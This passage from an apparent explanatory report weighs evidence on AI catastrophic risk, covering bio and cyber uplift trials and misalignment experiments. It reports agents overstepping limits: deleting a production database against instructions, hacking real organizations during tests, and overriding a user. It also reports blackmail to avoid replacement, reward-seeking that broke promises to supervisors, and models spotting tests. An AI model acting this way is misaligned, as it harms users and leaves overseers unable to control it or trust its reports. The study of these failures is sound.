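Shah and colleagues might classify this as a mistake, because the agent seems not to have understood what it was deleting. It later wrote that it had acted on assumptions it had not checked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. In a clearer case from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database with details of more than 1,200 executives after the user had told it to change nothing. The user restored the data.

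Other reported losses are of a similar size. An agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its count does not measure how serious the cases were.

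Some models have also harmed outsiders during safety tests, before deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists further incidents that summer involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

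Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six that led to unauthorized access to real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a harmful program that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers. The models had been instructed to break into a simulated target and wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognizing that the target was real.

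The public record of misalignment is probably incomplete, because an incident inside a developer's own systems may not be visible to anyone outside the company. Hospitals and banks, by contrast, usually notice when hackers lock their files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests, and that the company knew for weeks before Reuters revealed it. OpenAI said afterwards that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

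Nobody has documented an attempted AI takeover. In the incidents described here, agents exceeded their permissions while doing assigned tasks, and people stopped them or cleaned up afterwards. A takeover would require a system that could prevent people from stopping it or undoing what it did.

### What eighty quiet years can show

A long period without a disaster limits how likely that disaster can be. Suppose a deliberate biological attack with mass casualties has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and none has happened in 80 years. The chance of 80 years in a row without an attack is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. Any higher yearly chance would have made such a long period without an attack less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3.7% a 95% upper bound.

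The true risk could be far below this upper bound. Under Righetti's central estimate without AI, a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack, the chance of going 80 years without one is 89%. Under the estimate of about 1% a year for a future with capable AI, it is 45%. Eighty years without such an epidemic are therefore only about twice as likely under the first estimate as under the second, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. The upper bound also allows for a high risk, since 3.7% a year adds up to 31% over a decade.

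The calculation also works only if conditions stay the same. AI could change how many people can attempt an attack and how often they succeed, so the years before capable models existed are weak evidence about the years after. Counting only the recent years raises the upper bound sharply.

| Quiet years under the same conditions | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 25 | 11% |
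| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |

Models that can give expert-level help with biology have existed for only a few years, and they have kept changing during that time. So few safe years are compatible with almost any level of risk. Any argument that the risk is high or low has to rest on other evidence, such as experiments and knowledge of how attacks fail.

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because there are so many of them. An attacker can try thousands of targets from a distance, fail at most of them and try again the next day. The victims' computers often log these attempts. Researchers can compare attacks with and without AI and correct their estimates as new cases arrive, but they still have little data on the rare attacks that could kill many people.

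There is much less evidence about biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. Some failed attacks also go unnoticed. Japanese police did not know about Aum's spraying in 1990, and if the cult had disbanded before the sarin attack, the world might never have learned of it.

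No AI takeover has occurred, but until recently no AI system could plausibly have attempted one, so the absence of takeovers is little evidence about the risk. Estimating extinction risk from the historical record has a further problem, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the "anthropic shadow". Only survivors can keep records, so every historical record contains zero human extinctions, however dangerous the world is.

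## Experiments on how much AI helps attackers

Capable models are too new for the historical record to show what effect they have, so researchers run experiments. The most informative experiment would have people try to build a weapon with and without a model, but nobody can run it. Researchers instead test parts of the work or harmless substitutes for it.

The cheapest tests put written questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. In computer-based tasks, the model or a person using it writes code, analyses data or plans an experiment. In laboratory trials, people work with real equipment. Evaluators often combine methods. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both written questions and computer-based tasks for one OpenAI model. A study can measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps people, only if it includes a comparison group.

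### Question tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in laboratory work, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing succeeds at most about one time in sixteen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virologists scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

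The result surprised SecureBio's researchers, who had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge. One of them, Jasper Götting, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold those facts without that experience. If Götting is right, some of the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked can be put into words.

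Later models score higher still. GPT-6 Astra reached 55.8%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 58%. But small differences between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, one model's score fell from 59% to 55% and another's rose from 56% to 59%.

Refusals also affect the scores. On a separate 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63%), got 6 wrong and declined to answer 16 fully. OpenAI calculates an upper limit of 90% by counting those 16 as correct. SecureBio's method leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra's raw score is below the experts' benchmark of 80%, but both adjusted scores are above it.

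Models beat experts on some tests of this kind but not others. Astra scored 48% on fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%. On a similar test with published procedures, Astra scored 41% and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%.

Until 2025, a developer could cite scores below expert level as evidence that its model was safe. That evidence is mostly gone, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Test questions describe the problem in technical language and list the possible answers, while someone working in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, and fix the problem by hand.

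### The laboratory trial

In February 2026 two research teams published large trials of novices, with apparently opposite results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these trials, which took place in a real laboratory. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

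Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use only the internet, with language models blocked. All participants had four hours of training in how to use such models before they were assigned to a group.

The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus, and together modelled the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

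The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results, and the respondents also expected a clear advantage for the models. The internet group succeeded so rarely that even a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced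 a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models made no difference.

The group with models did better on finer measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without models, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the five tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

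Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing something. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used them therefore made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

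Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks without a teacher in eight weeks of half-days, and five of those nine had no access to an AI model. Half of the participants were studying or had studied a biological subject, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Even so, some novices can learn this kind of work from the internet alone, which is relevant to the risk whether or not AI models increase it.

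### The computer trial

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had a technical background and usually did a single coding task under only one of these conditions.

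| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five practical tasks | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Success with models | 5.2% completed the three core tasks | About 17% of answers correct |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

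Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without. However, the interval they give is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Novices without models answered about 5% of questions correctly and those with models a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times as many. That is still a large effect, although the novices with models got most answers wrong.

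On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, about what someone might get by lucky guessing. Novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average of 22.2%. They also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the comparison does not measure what a virologist could do with a model.

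The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25% and experts 33%. Novices asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. Novices with models beat every model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted online.

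Models made no real difference in one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. This suggests that much of the models' value in the other tasks came from finding and combining sources. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the task's instructions.

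About 90% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That is worrying for mid-2025 systems, but it does not show how a filter would respond to an open request for help with a weapon.

### How both results can be true

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in technology does not explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the trials, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A model can produce much of a written answer itself, but in the laboratory the user has to handle the pipette and keep the cells free of contamination, and a video may teach those skills better than text does.

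Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory than in a quiz, where copying a wrong answer loses one point. A novice who chooses the wrong material may discover the mistake only after days of failed work. Without the experience to catch the error, they may not even know that the material caused the failure.

The two trials also count success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for individual answers, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three difficult tasks. Help with an early task does not raise the number of people who finish if almost everyone gets stuck on a later one. In the laboratory trial, models helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway.

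The two results are closer than "no effect" and "4.16 times" suggest when both are expressed per task. The laboratory estimate is 1.42 times, with an interval whose upper end is 2.62, and the computer estimate is about 3.5 times. Models probably helped in both settings, and considerably more on the computer tasks than in the laboratory.

Automation could narrow the gap. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, leading models matched or exceeded experts, and one model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. The robot did the manual work that the novices in Boston had to learn to do themselves. Someone would still need to own or hire the robot, and a complete project requires much more than one successful procedure.

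### Newer models and more skilled users

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major set of test questions, but it took four people more than a year. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for such a trial. METR proposes a laboratory trial every six months, whose results could show how far to trust the faster tests run in between. That would work only for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards after release, and not for open-weight models, which stay in circulation whatever a later trial finds.

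Most of the published evidence on models from later in 2026 comes from question tests, computer tasks and exercises on paper. Partly as a precaution, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It says further laboratory trials could change that conclusion.

Anthropic has run exercises on paper with more skilled people. To test Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams used a version of the model without safeguards to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining and producing the material, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The help was weakest where the work was most physical, which fits the laboratory result. The teams rated the uplift themselves,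 and there was no comparison group.

In a second exercise, teams had to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. With so few teams, the rankings could easily change by chance, but both exercises suggest that a biologist can now use a model to work well outside her field.

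Experts who tried to design weapons with Mythos 5.1 reported more mixed results. Biologists gave it a median rating of 2 (saves an expert meaningful time) on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights few specialists in the world could provide). Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that the model presented guesses as facts and gave some figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught these errors, while others carried them into later work.

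Progress between models has been uneven. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, those using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. No participant produced a complete procedure.

These exercises are small, and the company that runs them also sells the model. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urges Anthropic to run more tests with people, develop new ones with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

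Evidence that AI helps experts in a real laboratory comes mainly from legitimate research. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can improve laboratory work when skilled people test its suggestions. The study was not an uplift trial, because no comparison group tried to improve the procedure without the model.

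Tests of whether AI can help design new biological agents are more reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra four tasks that required predicting how genetic changes affect proteins and viruses, and Astra fell short of the company's threshold on all four. The thresholds are rough, since they rest largely on the judgement of the company and a small group of outside experts. One older test also had a flaw, which OpenAI discovered by reading what the models had done. The models were not supposed to know that each question had exactly one right answer, but some early versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software.

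### Cyber tests

Cyber tests are easier to score than biological ones. In many, the model succeeds if it retrieves secret text hidden on a target computer. Others automatically check whether an attack program works. The main tasks are turning a known software flaw into an attack, finding a new flaw, and carrying out an attack with several stages. These tests usually measure what the model can do alone, so they don't show how much it helps a human attacker.

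OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra, including tests by the security company Irregular, show a large improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how programs function without their source code (262 cases, best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Break through software similar to OpenAI's internal systems (22 targets) | 4.5% | 45.5% |
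| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges, Irregular) | 15% | 38% |
| Carry out long attacks with several stages (10 scenarios, average success, Irregular) | 27% | 59% |

Here too, the result depends on the measure of success. Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the average for one who gets a single chance.

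Astra also scored 100% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of published flaws inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found two previously unreported flaws.

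OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas or direction. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A skilled researcher normally steers this kind of work, so the result is strong evidence that a model can replace some scarce expertise.

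Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more limited success. Most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems remained unsolved, neither model solved any in the highest category, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. OpenAI describes its own browser and operating system targets as hardened, so the two organizations may be using the word differently, or the longer runs with many copies of the model may explain the different results. Astra's success rate on Irregular's shorter challenges was 100% for finding and exploiting flaws but 52% for avoiding detection.

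Anthropic reports a similar rise. Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in its system card.

Tests are closer to reality for cyberattacks than for biology. An attack that works on the current release of a browser in a test will also work on other people's copies until the maker fixes the flaw, whereas someone with a correct answer about virology is still many steps from making a virus. But breaking into one program is only part of attacking an organization. The intruder may also have to move through an unfamiliar network while staff look for them, and then turn access into money or damage. The intrusions in Mexico and elsewhere show that people using models can do this against ordinary targets, but neither those cases nor the tests show that a model can black out a region.

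### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to lower these scores by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is attractive for open-weight models because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can teach the model the missing knowledge.

Suppose filtering cut a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model would still be capable, but it would fail twice as often, which would hinder an attacker who needed several steps in a row to succeed.

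Filtering may do less against cyberattacks than against biological ones. Breaking into software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, and no developer wants to remove those from a model it sells to programmers. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is more specialized. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim suggested to Transformer that developers exclude the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether. He thinks this would make models very hard to misuse and is probably worth the loss to some kinds of research. But a determined user could still give a filtered model the missing papers. A trial like the one Zhang and colleagues ran could measure how much ability this would restore, using filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

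### From a test score to an attack

The Boston participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could acquire materials, build a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. A model might help with those steps either more or less than it helped at the bench.

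Most biological tests also don't go beyond laboratory work. Götting told Transformer that the operational side of a biological attack is less well understood than the design and production of a pathogen. Anthropic's planning exercises cover the operational side, but only on paper, and researchers cannot test a plan to release a disease by carrying it out.

These experiments also cannot measure motive. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone who wanted to kill might persist for years or lose interest in a month. A trial of volunteers cannot show which is more common, or whether access to a capable model would tempt anyone to attempt an attack.

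Average results can hide rare users who matter a great deal. Suppose a model enabled one novice in 1,000 to finish a project they would otherwise have abandoned. A group of 77 people would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person, so a trial of that size would probably miss the effect. A million novices would include about a thousand such people.

Trials with experts would be especially useful given the concern about trained attackers, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new, and the research needs closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge. METR recommends starting pilot studies now, before companies need the results.

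Even if a perfect trial of experts showed that a model makes a team twice as likely to produce a virus, researchers would still have to rely on the scenarios to estimate how far the disease would spread, how governments would respond, and whether the survivors could rebuild.

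## Experiments on misaligned behaviour in AI models

Most experiments on misalignment test a model acting alone, whereas uplift trials need volunteers because they measure what a person can do with a model. Researchers give the model a goal in a made-up situation, make the goal conflict with its instructions or with ordinary ethics, and count how often it misbehaves. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the usual setup, in which the model has tools or sensitive information and then faces competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. CSIS calls these experiments stress tests and warns against treating them as examples of ordinary use.

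Other experiments change a model's training and compare its behaviour before and after. They provide more evidence about why a model misbehaves, but less about how often it does.

### The blackmail tests

In the best-known scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025, a model working for a fictional company learns from the company's emails that an engineer is about to replace it with a newer model and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that Anthropic tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models as well as its own. *Teaching Claude why*, a later Anthropic summary, reports that Claude Opus 4 made such threats up to 96% of the time, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

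Other developers' models may have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a replication in which models from several companies refused to blackmail an executive or carry out corporate espionage. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less public scenarios. Newer models' training data may include descriptions of the original scenarios, so a refusal could reflect familiarity with a famous test.

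### Teaching a model the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly attribute this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in safety training, though they also considered whether training had rewarded it by accident. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When a model had to act alone with an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI, and seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

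The team then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant does no harm | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
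| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Chats in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About zero |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that included good reasons for it. The advice chats also needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of scenarios, even though in the chats the user faces the dilemma and the assistant just gives advice. The quality of that advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character.

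In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

A low score can still be misleading, because a developer who trains a model directly on a test may leave much of the misbehaviour in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

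### Models that side with the grader

Goal misgeneralization is hard to spot during training, because a model that only tries to please its automatic grader can look exactly like one that does what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models respond, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

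Each copy then received a programming task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tried this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
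|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was also more honest than the early one when the documents said that the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested for honesty only in such cases could therefore conclude that training had improved the model.

The same pattern appeared in morally neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Over the training run, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted or what European law required. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open-weight model and 86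 for a version that had learned to tamper with its tests. For a second model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

All the o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they do not describe the product that customers used. The tasks were short, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Pleasing a grader is also very different from seeking power. Højmark and colleagues worry mainly about situations where no grader is present or the grader is easy to fool, because a model whose honesty depends on a reward may stop being honest there.

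### When harmful training spreads

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour after narrow training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when people then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes told them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity.

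*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching had this effect. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the change. One explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large, showed it consistently. The models learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven cases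 where the problem appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training material, including bad financial advice and insecure code. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. They found no clear relationship between model size and the shift, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mostly in larger models. Part of the disagreement may come from the training material, since insecure code seems to affect small models less than bad advice does.

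These results connect misalignment with misuse. Someone who trains an open-weight model for a harmful purpose may also change how it behaves towards everyone, including themselves. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that such training gives bad actors an easy way to make a model broadly misaligned. Careful early training may not prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training text differed in how it portrayed AI, and all four became misaligned after narrow harmful training.

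But an attacker gains little from this change. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, deception rose in every model, while answers about CBRN weapons changed least. Average coherence also fell in all eight models, in one case by 27 percentage points, so a criminal could end up with an assistant too deceptive and incoherent to rely on.

It is also unclear whether such a model has acquired the kind of aim that could lead it to attempt a takeover. The model gives vicious answers to many unrelated questions, which is a broad change in character, but these tests do not show that it would work towards any particular result over time.

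Misuse and misalignment can also appear in the same test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a fictional founder who asks an AI agent to send investors a misleading notice while closing his company. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notice and helped to hide a payment to the founder. In another, it sent the notice but later passed evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The paper calls the first behaviour harmful compliance and the second agentic misalignment. Many people would prefer the second, but the agent still overrode its user on its own judgement.

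### Do contrived scenarios matter?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare this kind of research to attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Excited researchers collected striking anecdotes until one of them, Herbert Terrace, studied the recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting his chimpanzee. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers may be doing something similar when they write scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

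Summerfield and colleagues also argue that the frightening story can obscure an ordinary conflict between instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another was better might waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not show how he behaves offstage.

There is evidence that a model's role affects its behaviour. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4.1's blackmail rate in the affair scenario fell from 65% to 11% when researchers assigned it the role of a "principal". The effect of the name Claude in Anthropic's tests also supports this.

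Measurement is another weakness of emergent misalignment experiments. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and the cutoff. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Unusual training of any kind may therefore produce a few bad answers.

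However, role-play can still cause harm. If an agent has access to a real email account, any threat it sends reaches a real person, whether or not the agent is acting out a story. Companies also routinely give their agents roles and goals, and they cannot foresee every conflict. Lynch and colleagues cite one case outside the laboratory, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. One incident cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that coercive behaviour also occurs outside staged tests.

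Some people defend the research as a precaution, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues accept that preliminary results can justify monitoring and incident reporting, and that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco. But they distinguish between acting on uncertain evidence and describing it as settled. Summerfield and colleagues likewise object to the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of proof.

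The criticism that the scenarios are contrived is strongest against the original blackmail results, which mainly show that models *can* behave this way. It is weaker against experiments that keep the scenario fixed and change only the training. One copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time and another 9%, and the scenario cannot explain that difference because both copies faced the same one. A contrived scenario does still limit how confidently anyone can apply those percentages to other situations.

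### Comparing these experiments with uplift trials

| | Uplift trials | Experiments on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Help with one step towards a known kind of attack | A tendency to act against instructions or intentions |
| What a catastrophe would still require | Someone with the motive, the materials and success at every other step | A lasting aim, much greater capabilities and an opportunity to use them |
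| How they can mislead | Volunteers differ from attackers | A model may behave differently in a test |

Growing a virus in a laboratory dish is an early step on a known path to a pandemic, but nobody can describe the path from a blackmail email to a takeover in similar detail. In Carlsmith's six-step argument, these experiments bear mainly on how hard it is to make a system safe and on whether a deployed system would seek power in unintended ways. They provide almost no evidence on whether such behaviour could grow until humanity permanently lost control, so a 22% rate of misbehaviour does not imply a 22% chance of takeover. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. CSIS adds that nobody has shown that deployed models have lasting aims incompatible with human control.

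Misalignment experiments have an advantage over uplift trials because they test the possible source of the danger, the model itself, whereas uplift trials use people such as Boston undergraduates as stand-ins for terrorists. Researchers can also repeat a misalignment scenario thousands of times without recruiting anyone. However, a model may behave differently if it detects a test, which is not a concern with the cells grown in an uplift trial, and some models' written reasoning includes remarks that a scenario may be a test.

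A model can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. If it never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar situations in real use would produce about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Critics and worried researchers both have reason to doubt these assumptions.

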